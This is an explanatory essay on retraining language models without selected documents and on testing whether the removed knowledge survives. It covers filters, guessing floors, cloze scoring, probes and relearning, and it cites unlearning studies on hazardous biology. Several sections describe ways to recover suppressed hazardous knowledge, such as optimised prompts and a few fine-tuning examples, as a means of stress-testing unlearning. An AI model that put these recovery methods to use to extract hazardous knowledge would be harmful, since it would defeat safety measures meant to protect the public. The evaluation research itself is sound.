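# Pretraining language models without selected documents to test whether knowledge survives

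## What it means to retrain a model without certain documents

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It learns to do this mostly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, from a large collection of documents called a corpus. For most current models, the corpus consists mainly of web pages. The training procedure splits the corpus into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the model predict each token from those before it. It repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far off the predictions were. Nobody enters facts by hand, so if a model completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence", something in the corpus made that answer likely, and it makes sense to ask which documents did.

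The most direct way to test whether knowledge survives without certain documents is to leave them out of the corpus, train a new model on the rest, and ask it and a model trained on the full corpus the same questions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this with a 4.8-billion-parameter model in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* and called it counterfactual re-training. The model trained on the full corpus is the baseline model. The facts whose documents are left out are the target facts, or the target domain when a whole subject is left out. A supporting document states a target fact or gives enough information to infer it. Residual knowledge is the retrained model's remaining knowledge of the target facts, excluding what it can guess.

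### The quantity sought, and what one pair of models says about it

Training involves chance. The parameters start from random values and the documents arrive in random order, so two runs on an identical corpus end in different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, accordingly treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and it is this distribution that the corpus determines. The quantity sought is then a difference between two averages:

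*effect of the documents = expected score with the documents − expected score without them*

The score is the share of questions about the target facts that a model answers correctly. "Expected" means averaged over many runs that differ only by chance.

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) estimated a quantity closely related to this one for single documents. They scored each model by its accuracy on the document's own words, and they also averaged over random choices of the rest of the corpus. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. Roughly 100 models were therefore trained on any given document and roughly 300 were not, and the estimate was the difference between the two groups' average accuracy. They could use the same 400 models for every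 document in the dataset.

Almost nobody can afford hundreds of runs with larger models, so the usual experiment compares one model trained with the documents to one trained without them. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, shows that when the two models train on complementary halves of the data, the difference between them is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the effect. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions, but it can be far off in any single case.

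A small net change in accuracy between a single pair of models can obscure many changes on individual facts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia minus the sentences about facts the first had learned. On the 3,221 test facts with reasonable support in the corpus, accuracy fell from 20.5 to 17.3 percent, a net loss of about 100 facts. The retrained model got 261 facts wrong that the baseline had right, so it must have gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the removal of competing answers (with Warsaw gone, Prague can become the top answer to the question about the Czech Republic). That is plausible for some of them, but the two runs also saw their data in different orders, and one run on each side is too few to tell how many of the changes, in either direction, were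 due to chance.

A single pair of models can exactly answer the narrower question of how one particular model would have turned out on different data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) study this question in *MAGIC*, fixing the starting parameters, the data order and everything else that could vary. This removes chance from the answer, but the answer holds only for that model. A claim that knowledge of a fact depends on certain documents is about training in general, so testing it requires averages over training runs.

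### Choosing the documents, and two senses of "responsible"

Name matching is the oldest way to choose which documents to remove. For the question about Dante's birthplace, Kandpal and colleagues selected every document that mentions both Dante and Florence, using software that links names in text to entries in a database. This method is crude, but it takes little enough computation to run on a whole corpus. When they read one matched document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. A filter's precision is the share of the documents it catches that are on target. Its recall is the share of all on-target documents that it catches, which is much harder to measure because someone would have to find the documents the filter missed.

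When the target is a subject area, there may be no pair of names to search for. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that lacked knowledge of hazardous biology. They used a list of technical terms to flag documents and, in part of their work, passed the flagged ones to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the topic.

Both approaches depend only on what a text is about. Attribution methods instead start with a trained model and one of its outputs, and give each training document an attribution score that estimates how much the document changed that output. Their application to facts goes back to *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), which named the task "fact tracing" and provided test sets with known supporting examples.

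Different search methods can lead to different documents, because the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that change the model's answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared an attribution method with ordinary keyword search on a model of 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while the attribution method was better at finding passages that change the model's answer. To test a passage's effect, the researchers gave the finished model one more training step on it and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

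Text can influence a model's answer without containing that answer. Sindlinger and colleagues classified the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact in their Wikipedia model. They found that 19 percent named both entities in the fact and 66 percent named just one. Some were only datelines giving a city and a day. Chang and colleagues found many passages that seem to strengthen a model's general expectations about common names or about the kind of answer a relation takes. A model trained on text that often links Florence with Renaissance poets may give Florence as Dante's birthplace, even if nothing in its training data said where he was born.

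I would not rely too heavily on the 66 percent figure, because it comes from small models and from scores that exaggerate very short sentences, as the paper notes.

Chang and colleagues also found that the documents that state a fact and those that most influence the model's answer overlap more as models and training sets grow. But an experiment tests different things depending on which kind it removes. Removing the documents that state a fact shows whether the model needed to read it stated, while removing the most influential documents shows whether the attribution method found the ones the answer depends on. In the second case, the corpus may still state the fact explicitly.

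### The reference for other methods, and its price

Attribution scores are predictions about retraining. The usual formulas approximate how an output would change if the model were trained again without a given document. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that the target should be kept separate from the approximation used to estimate it. Here the target is the change that retraining actually produces. In the standard test, researchers retrain on many random subsets of the data, several times per subset to average out chance, and check how well the predicted outputs correlate with the real ones. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) aims to make this test more efficient. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a simpler check on planted errors, such as training text in which Canada has replaced Italy. Researchers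 delete the ten top-ranked examples for each entity, retrain, and count how often the error still appears.

Unlearning methods, which alter a finished model to remove some piece of knowledge, should also be compared with a retrained model. They aim to make a model behave as though it had never been trained on the documents, which is true of the retrained model. O'Brien and colleagues offer their filtered models for this comparison.

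Measuring each document's effect separately takes one full training run per document. C4, the web corpus that Chang and colleagues used, has 365 million passages, and they describe pretraining a large model as expensive to do even once. Removing documents in bulk makes counterfactual retraining feasible. Kandpal and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each band of document frequency, deleted the matched documents for all of them together, and needed only one retrained model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They kept costs down by training just long enough for the baseline model to reach 50 percent on their test of hazardous biology, and spent the rest of their budget on filtered versions. Bulk removal measures the effect of the whole group but doesn't identify which documents in it mattered.

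### From scratch or from an existing model

Training from scratch starts with random parameters, so the retrained model learns only from the filtered corpus. Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on new text. It takes less compute, but the model keeps much of what it learned before. If the earlier corpus contained the target facts, filtering the new text does not remove the model's knowledge of them.

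Removing documents only from a later stage of training suits some questions. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, from which they had deleted chosen facts. Since the Persian text no longer contained those facts, correct answers in Persian could be evidence that the model had carried the knowledge over from English. But they wouldn't show that a model can know a fact it has never read, because this model may have read it in English.

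*Rewriting History* (2025) takes a middle approach. It alters pretraining documents and resumes training OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from checkpoints saved after 2,000 and 3,000 steps, when the model had seen only the start of its corpus. It also trains a smaller OLMo 2 model from scratch for 10,000 steps. Early checkpoints have had less chance to learn the facts, but short runs are also weaker evidence about a fully trained model. The single extra training step that Chang and colleagues used is at the far end of this range. It measures how much a fully trained model gains from reading a passage once more, which may differ from how much it would have lost by never reading it.

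### Floor and surviving share

A retrained model that answers 40 percent of the questions correctly may know a good deal or nothing, depending on how well it could do by guessing. The floor is the score of a model that cannot know the facts. It can lie above random chance, because questions give things away: as Oji and colleagues point out, a Persian name suggests an Iranian city, and if the other options are cities elsewhere, that is enough to pick the right birthplace. With the floor in hand, one can state how much knowledge outlived the removal:

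*surviving share = (retrained score − floor) ÷ (baseline score − floor)*

In an invented example with four options per question, the baseline model scores 70 percent, the retrained model scores 40 percent, and a model that cannot know the facts scores 30 percent. Subtracting that 30 percent floor from the other two scores gives a surviving share of 10 ÷ 40, or a quarter. Using random chance, 25 percent, as the floor would give 15 ÷ 45, or a third. Dividing 40 by 70, with no correction for guessing, would give a share of more than half.

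The measure breaks down when the baseline model scores barely above the floor, because the divisor is then close to zero. This can happen with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found little difference between their two models on questions with few matched documents, because both did badly. The baseline model had barely any of this knowledge to lose, so the small difference is not evidence that knowledge survived the removal.

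### Less text means less training

Deleting documents removes more than the target facts. Kandpal and colleagues removed about 30 percent of C4, and because the original and retrained models each went through their data once, the retrained one took 30 percent fewer training steps. It performed slightly worse overall. To address this, they looked only at the questions whose documents they had removed, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the missing facts, because a generally weaker model would do worse on those questions too. Deletion also removes vocabulary, style and facts about neighbouring subjects. These problems are smaller when less text is deleted. Oji and colleagues removed only the sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a target fact, and lost 0.61 percent of their Persian tokens.

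Researchers can make up for removed documents by repeating or substituting other text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data, so that every model processed 550 billion tokens. In the last phase of training for one version, they also replaced the removed documents with ones that their term list had flagged but their classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific writing about the same. This equalises the length of training, but the filtered models' training data included some repeated or substituted text that the baseline model's did not.

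The other remedy is a random-removal control, another model trained with a similar amount of unrelated text deleted. Oji and colleagues built theirs by deleting sentences at random while keeping every sentence that mentions the subject or object of any fact in their test set. If the control model still answers well and the filtered model does not, the shorter corpus cannot explain the difference. However, random deletion does not remove the same kind of text as the filter. A biology filter removes mostly biology, while a control that loses the same number of tokens from across the corpus keeps most of the surrounding science from which a model might have worked out the answer.

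## Tests for knowledge that remains after removal

The surviving share depends on the test used to produce its three scores. The same retrained model may seem to know little when it has to write out an answer and a fair amount when it can pick one from a list. A tester can also probe further by showing the model solved examples, reading its internal activations or training it more. These more intensive tests reveal more of what the model knows, but they also give it more chances to learn things it didn't know before the test.

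### Multiple choice

In a multiple-choice test, the tester gives the model a question with lettered options and records which letter the model assigns the highest probability. This measures whether the model can recognise the right answer, which takes less knowledge than producing it. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 four-option questions that experts wrote as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 percent, while always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent.

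To find questions whose answers can be guessed from the options alone, three other language models were shown the options without the questions. The models scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 percent. All three chose correctly on 405 questions, whereas three independent random guessers would all be correct on about 20. Removing the 405 left a "robust" subset of 868.

Some guessing is possible even on the 868 remaining questions. The published percentages imply that the same three models, still without seeing the questions, got 33.5, 28.7 and 26.8 percent of them right. So 25 percent is probably too low a baseline for guessing, and the filtered biology models' scores of about 34 percent on this subset may reflect little knowledge. The three figures aren't exact baselines either, because these models know biology and can sometimes reject an option that would be false whatever the question was. For the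 same reason, the 405 dropped questions probably include some that did test knowledge.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss knowledge, because the model has to be able to use the format. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from a web corpus and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Among the smaller models, even those trained on the unfiltered corpus scored too poorly on multiple-choice tests to show whether filtering had an effect, so they measured loss on medical articles instead. They gave the 1.8-billion-parameter models extra training on multiple-choice questions from many subjects before testing them.

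A filter that removes exam questions along with hazardous text can lower a model's test score by leaving it with less practice at answering such questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training their baseline model and one filtered model on 98,764 more documents of multiple-choice questions, from which they had removed anything their term list flagged. On the robust subset, the baseline gained 2.1 points and the filtered model gained 2.0. If lack of practice had caused the gap between the two models, the filtered model should have gained more.

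### Cloze scoring and the choice of wrong answers

Cloze scoring hides the options from the model. The tester attaches each answer to the question in turn, or inserts it into a sentence, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the results. A long answer would lose this comparison unfairly, since every extra token multiplies in another probability below one, so testers usually average over the tokens:

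*score of an answer = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n*

Here n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model assigns to one token given all the text before it. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues had to exclude 197 WMDP-Bio questions that make no sense without the list of answers, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. That left 1,076 questions.

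The cloze format is harder for every model. The baseline biology model scored 52.8 percent on the full multiple-choice test, 43.2 percent on the robust subset and 36.3 percent on the cloze set. If the cloze floor is near 25 percent, the baseline score can fall by only about 11 points. The cloze set can also hide real differences between models. Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, beat the baseline by 9 points on the robust subset but scored almost the same on the cloze set. One likely reason is that cloze scores depend on wording. A model that has learned that Dante was born in Florence may still give little probability to "the Tuscan capital".

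Oji and colleagues wrote five Persian sentences for each kind of fact and averaged the scores to make the results depend less on wording. For any one model, accuracy varied by at most 5.2 points across the five sentences. The choice of wrong answers had a larger effect. The tester still compares the right answer with four particular wrong ones, even when the model never sees the options together.

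Each of the 500 facts had two sets of wrong answers. One set came at random from the answers to other questions of the same kind, and the other was chosen to be close to the truth. For a capital city, the close answers were the country's largest other city, the capitals of its neighbours and places with similar names. For an Iranian's birthplace, they were other major Iranian cities. A model whose Persian training text no longer mentioned the facts' subjects scored 42.4 percent with the random wrong answers and 32.4 percent with the close ones, although its knowledge was the same both times.

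The guessing floor also depends on the choice of wrong answers. A model trained only on English scored 31.4 percent on the Persian sentences with random wrong answers and 26.0 percent with close ones, when chance is 20 percent. Subtracting each floor from the matching score of the model under test leaves 11.0 points with random wrong answers and 6.4 with close ones, so the correction removes only part of the guessing. The English-only model probably couldn't use the hints in a Persian name as well as the model under test could. A better floor would come from a model that is fluent in Persian but has learned none of the facts.

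Changing the wrong answer options reversed one of Oji and colleagues' findings. Among facts the model got right in English, they compared its accuracy on Persian subjects with its accuracy on subjects known around the world. When the wrong options were random, the model did better on the Persian subjects (55.2 to 48.7 percent). When they were close to the right answer, it did worse (25.0 to 41.5 percent). Oji and colleagues attribute the first result to names that give away a region, which is convincing because the English-only model showed the same preference. But the 25.0 percent is about 6 facts out of 24, too few to say how large the real difference is.

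### Free response

In a free-response test, the model writes its own answer and a grader marks it. The model has no listed options to eliminate, so it rarely guesses correctly unless the question has only a few plausible answers. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat, asked them common health questions, and had another language model judge whether each reply was relevant, coherent and correct.

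Open questions showed a clearer difference between removing whole medical documents and removing individual medical tokens than multiple choice did. Models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. On the open questions, the model trained without medical tokens gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the baseline model, while removing whole documents had a milder effect. At least one of the two filtered models therefore retained some medical knowledge that the exams did not detect.

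Free-response questions, however, test whether a model can write a coherent answer as well as whether it knows the fact. The filtered models' replies were often incoherent and sometimes repetitive (one answer about bone cysts repeated the word "bacteria" over and over). Such a model might fail to express a fact that it would recognise in a list. Rathi and Radford also gave the models ordinary non-medical instructions and found no major loss, which rules out a general inability to write but not one specific to medicine.

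Grading also introduces errors. A judge that accepts vague health advice as correct will overestimate what the model knows, while one that requires an exact match will reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

### Facts a model has stored but cannot answer questions about

A model may have learned a fact even if it scores zero on it in free response, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed why in *Physics of Language Models*. They made up 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained a small language model from scratch on only these biographies, for hundreds of passes. Then they trained it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half.

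When each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model predicted the first token of each fact from the preceding text more than 99 percent of the time, but it correctly answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the second half. It did best on birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, did no better. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and order, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6 percent.

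Allen-Zhu and Li traced the failure with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's internal activations. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe placed just after the person's name identified the employer about 1 percent of the time, no better than chance. A probe placed just before the employer's name was right more than 99 percent of the time. The model had evidently linked the employer to the preceding sentences, which are missing from a question that gives only the person's name. With five varied biographies, the probe could predict nearly all six facts right after the person's name.

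This matters for filtering because the documents a filter misses may be few and uniform, for example one page copied across many websites. A model could memorize that page and still fail every question about it. So even if the model scores at the floor, the fact may still be in its parameters. A simple extra check would be to give the model the opening of a missed document and see whether it continues with the fact.

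The effect is probably weaker in models trained on the web. Allen-Zhu and Li found that giving some people varied biographies also improved answers about people who had only one. Mixing questions and answers into pretraining raised accuracy on single biographies to 86.6 percent. Web text contains plenty of varied biographies and plenty of questions with answers, so an ordinary model is unlikely to fail 90 percent of the time. A null result is still less reliable for rare facts than for well-covered ones.

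### Few-shot and optimised prompts

Few-shot prompting places solved questions before the one the model has to answer. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 question-and-answer pairs that were not part of the test. The examples show the model what sort of answer to give, so they can bring out knowledge it doesn't use when given the question alone. But they can also show it that the longest option tends to be right, or include information that helps with the next question. Filtered models can use such information well, since they did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A fair few-shot test therefore uses examples about unrelated target facts and gives the floor model the same ones. Even then, a null result may only mean that those 16 examples didn't help.

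More aggressive testers use a program to search for the prompt. The program adjusts a string of tokens, often meaningless to a human reader, until the model gives the desired answers to a few sample questions. The tester then puts that string before all the other questions. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that such a string could itself contain the answers. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. In the case they examine, a model answered nearly 55 percent of about 1,300 four-option questions correctly, and encoding that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits.

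The calculation shows that the string could hold the answers, but not that it does. A program that works from fewer than ten questions has access to fewer than 20 bits of answers, and it can't copy answers it has never seen. To support the argument, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio answers until it had memorised them, used that copy to search for a string, and gave the string to the original model. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The copy could have passed on answers through the string. But the original model had never had its biology knowledge removed, so the string may partly have helped it use what it already knew. Repeating the experiment with a model that cannot know the answers would separate the two explanations.

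The effect of an optimised prompt also depends on how the tester scores the answer. Feng and colleagues found that such a prompt restored nearly all of an unlearned model's accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the option letters, but little of it when they compared the answers' full text. The prompt may mainly make the model better at multiple choice, which is a reason to repeat any prompt-based finding in cloze form.

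### Linear probes

Because a probe reads the activations directly, it can find information that never reaches the model's output. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines "hidden knowledge" as a case where some function of the model's internal state ranks answers more accurately than any function of its visible output. Across three language models, it found that internal scoring measured more knowledge than every output-based score tested, with an average relative gap of 40 percent. A cloze test on a retrained model could therefore understate how much knowledge remains.

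A probe can learn the answers itself instead of detecting knowledge stored in the language model. The tester trains the probe, a classifier, on activations paired with correct answers, and it can pick up regularities in those answers that the language model never encoded. Testing the probe on facts held out of its training helps, provided those facts can't be guessed from the others. Training the same probe on a floor model shows how well it can do without stored knowledge.

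A probe's success can also overstate how much knowledge remains if its task is too easy. Rathi and Radford found that probes on their filtered models could tell medical tokens from non-medical ones almost as well as probes on the baseline, but fell well short of it at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. They attribute the first result to the models having learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which doesn't require knowledge of the subject.

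A probe's failure to find a fact is also hard to interpret. In the biography experiment, a probe couldn't detect the employer at one position in the text but easily detected it at another. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes earlier work which found that internal signals of whether a statement is true carry over poorly from one dataset to another, so a probe built on one set of facts may fail on the next for reasons unrelated to removal. Deeb and Roger (2024) object more fundamentally, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, that a probe can only find information present in the model's activations for a given input, and the parameters may hold information that the input doesn't activate. They cite RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on an unwanted topic. Probes find little in models treated with RMU, but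 skilful prompting can still elicit the unwanted answers.

### Relearning tests

A relearning test trains the model further and measures how quickly the missing performance returns. The test is most convincing when the new training text contains none of the answers. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RMU cut a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4 to 29.9 percent. Training on five examples from outside the unlearned material then raised it to 62.4 percent. Five examples like these can't teach a model hundreds of answers, so the knowledge must have remained in the model.

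O'Brien and colleagues ran a similar check by training filtered models further on Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while models whose knowledge had only been suppressed recovered quickly.

The result is much harder to interpret when the new text covers the target domain. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on 305 million tokens from papers on the hazardous topics, and even a model with no prior knowledge would learn something from those. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time has no reliable baseline. If accuracy returns after some number of steps, nobody can say whether that is fast enough to show that the knowledge was only hidden. A model that still knows neighbouring subjects will also learn faster than one that must first learn the vocabulary.

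Retrained models are a possible source of the missing baseline, since they learned the subject late or not at all. Rathi and Radford made this comparison with models of 1.8 billion parameters, training each on medical papers until it matched the baseline model's loss. The model treated with RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens than the one trained with medical tokens removed, but only 1.5 times fewer than the one trained without medical documents. Either filtering by document left a good deal of medical knowledge behind, or relearning speed barely distinguishes hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, and the speeds alone aren't enough to tell which.

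#### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids teaching the model the answers. They start with a strict definition of removal: if the true answer to a question had been different, the finished model's parameters would be the same, apart from chance. This means the parameters and the answer have zero mutual information. A retrained model meets this standard if nothing left in its corpus depends on the answer.

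To test whether knowledge remains after removal, researchers take target facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They split these into five groups of 157, train the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. The training may undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it shouldn't teach the model any fact in the fifth group. If accuracy on that group rises well above the floor, the information was already in the parameters.

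They applied the test to several unlearning methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same extra training. That ratio isn't corrected for guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, but the conclusion that most of it did still holds.

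Two controls make the result more convincing. To check for leaks between groups, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays and ran the test on a model that had never seen them. The best accuracy they could get was 31.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from chance. To check that the test detects knowledge that is present, they taught a model a set of invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35 percent, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Training on some of the suppressed birthdays then raised accuracy on the rest to 83 percent.

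The leak check is essential because facts that look independent may not be. Feng and colleagues trained a model on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about fictional authors and tested it on others they had held back. The model was older than the fictional authors, so it couldn't have known anything about them, yet its accuracy on the held-back questions rose significantly, evidently because the invented lives followed patterns. The problem is worse for a whole subject such as biology, where learning one part helps with the rest. Deeb and Roger say that their test doesn't suit broad skills for this reason.

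A null result on this test doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent either. Deeb and Roger note that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. The test can also fail when nothing has been hidden. In the biography experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model on questions about some people and tested it on others, and it failed although it could recite every biography. This finding is more relevant to filtered models, in which nothing suppresses the facts but the model may have memorized a few leftover documents.

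### Which tests support which claim

One sound positive result is enough to claim that some knowledge survived removal. A cloze test with closely matched wrong answers can provide that result if the retrained model clearly beats a floor model on the same items. Correct specifics in free response are even stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. A multiple-choice score above 25 percent is not enough without a measured floor.

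The claim that a model can no longer answer questions about the target facts requires a baseline model that scores well above the floor and a retrained model that scores close to the floor. Multiple choice and cloze scoring should agree, and the retrained model should have had enough practice with the question format. If people will chat with the model, the tests should also include free response questions. Probes and further training are unnecessary because the claim concerns only how the model answers questions.

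Claiming that the knowledge is absent from the parameters requires much more evidence. The retrained model should score no higher than a model without the knowledge when given few-shot prompts, after training on unrelated text, and after training on other target facts. It should also fail to continue the wording of documents the filter may have missed. Each test needs a positive control, such as a model with planted facts, to show that it can detect the knowledge when it is present. Even null results on every test rule out only knowledge that those tests could have detected.

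Relearning tests on target-domain text estimate how much text and computation someone would need to give the model the knowledge. A developer who plans to release a model's parameters may care most about this amount. It can be large even if the model knew a few of the facts at the start, and small if the model knew none of them but learns the subject easily.

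## How many documents a model needs to learn a fact

Name matching and topic classifiers both miss some documents, and those left in the corpus may be enough to teach a retrained model the fact. Some researchers have studied how many documents this takes by comparing common and rare facts in existing corpora, and others by inserting facts and controlling the number of copies.

### Counting the documents that support a fact

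Before their retraining run, Kandpal and colleagues compared common and rare facts in models that were already trained. Their name-linking software took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of public training text on a 128-core machine. For each test question, they paired the main entity in the accepted answers with the entity in the question that shared the most documents with it, then counted the documents containing both. They dropped questions with a count of zero because they thought these were probably linking errors.

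The relevant count is of documents that mention both the question entity and the answer entity. Counts of either entity alone also correlate with accuracy, but only because famous entities tend to appear together more often. Among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents, single-entity counts did not correlate with accuracy.

The count overstates how many documents give the answer. In the hand check described earlier, about 60 percent of the matched documents were relevant but only a third gave the answer, so a count of 10,000 may include only about 3,300 that do. If that proportion is the same for common and rare facts, correcting the count would shift a plot of accuracy against the logarithm of the count sideways without changing its slope. The equal proportion is an assumption, because the published check gives one figure for all questions.

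The best-known result comes from BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, released in 2022. It saw four solved examples before answering questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia dataset, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. Accuracy was 25 percent on questions with about 10 matched documents and above 55 percent on those with about 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern in another family of models and on a second set of questions.

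Larger models were more accurate. On questions with more than 100,000 matched documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. On questions with fewer than 100, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, but so slowly that matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters. That is over five million times the size of the largest model in the fit, so the extrapolation mainly shows that increasing model size alone did little to improve accuracy on rare facts.

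#### Whether rare facts are simply harder

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder for reasons unrelated to training data. They used questions that five people had each answered, and scored one person's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matched documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their accuracy shows that the rare questions were clearly worded and the answers were easy to find in the text. It doesn't show that rare facts are as easy to memorise as common ones. Models given the right paragraph also did better on rare questions, which supports the same limited conclusion.

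Rare facts might be harder to store partly because of how models split up words. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in their review of research on rare knowledge, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that tokenizers break rare names into long strings of fragments. A model that has to reproduce such a name exactly has more chances to make a mistake, however many documents it has read.

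### Newer models and better counts

The BLOOM figures are now mainly of historical interest, but later models show the same dependence. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and compared them with other small open models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. They rewrote each question as a sentence for the model to complete.

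| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the two entities often appear together |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

OLMo-2-1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, nearly 200 times the 21.6 billion in the longest LMEnt run. It scored 8 points higher than the LMEnt model on the frequent pairs, and its overall accuracy was almost twice as high. Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to rare facts. More text therefore helps with rare facts even in a small model, presumably because facts that are rare in Wikipedia appear more often in a larger corpus. These models are still weak, and nobody can run the same comparison on a model whose corpus is private.

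Counting methods have improved too. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns pages about the city. Gottesman and colleagues combined Wikipedia's hyperlinks, an entity linker and software that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. Of the 400 million mentions they found, at least 80 million came only from that software, judging by the totals for each method. As they retrieved more passages per entity, the precision of string searches fell as low as 27 percent, while their method stayed above 97 percent. These figures are for finding an entity, so they can't be compared with the 60 percent for finding a document relevant to a question.

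The same work found that models learn a fact better when the text names the entities. Filters that match names are most likely to miss passages that use pronouns and descriptions instead, but models also seem to learn less from those passages.

Other studies count different things. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) requires both entities to appear in the same sentence. This excludes long documents that mention the two in unrelated places, but also passages that name Dante in one sentence and give his birthplace in the next. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often an entity appears under any name from how often it appears under the name used in the question. An entity might appear thousands of times but rarely under that name.

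Frequency can also let a model guess an answer it hasn't learned. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of OLMo-2-13B. Larger countries tended to be mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 between log area and log mentions. A model asked which of two countries is larger could therefore do fairly well by naming the one mentioned more often in its training data, without having learned either country's area. Part of the link between frequency and accuracy may come from such shortcuts.

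### What happens at each exposure

Experimenters can insert made-up facts into training to separate the number of exposures from everything else that distinguishes common facts. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, using OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They resumed training from saved checkpoints and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. (This is a different team from the Chang and colleagues who compared attribution with keyword search.)

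The researchers trained the models on 120 passages. Forty appeared ten times each in identical wording, 100 training steps apart. Another 40 appeared on the same schedule but were reworded each time, and the last 40 appeared only once. Training then continued on ordinary text. At every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the ends of test sentences. Some test sentences repeated a sentence from the passage, some reworded one, and some required the model to combine information from several.

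The probability of the right ending rose within a few steps of each exposure and then fell back until the next. Because it didn't fall all the way, the gains accumulated. After the last exposure the loss slowed with time, roughly following this rule:

*share of the gain lost between step t₁ and step t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ ÷ t₁)*

For the 7-billion-parameter model resumed after 500 billion tokens, *a* was about 0.25 for identical passages tested with reworded sentences. This means the model lost a quarter of its peak gain between 10 and 100 steps after the last exposure, and another quarter between 100 and 1,000 steps.

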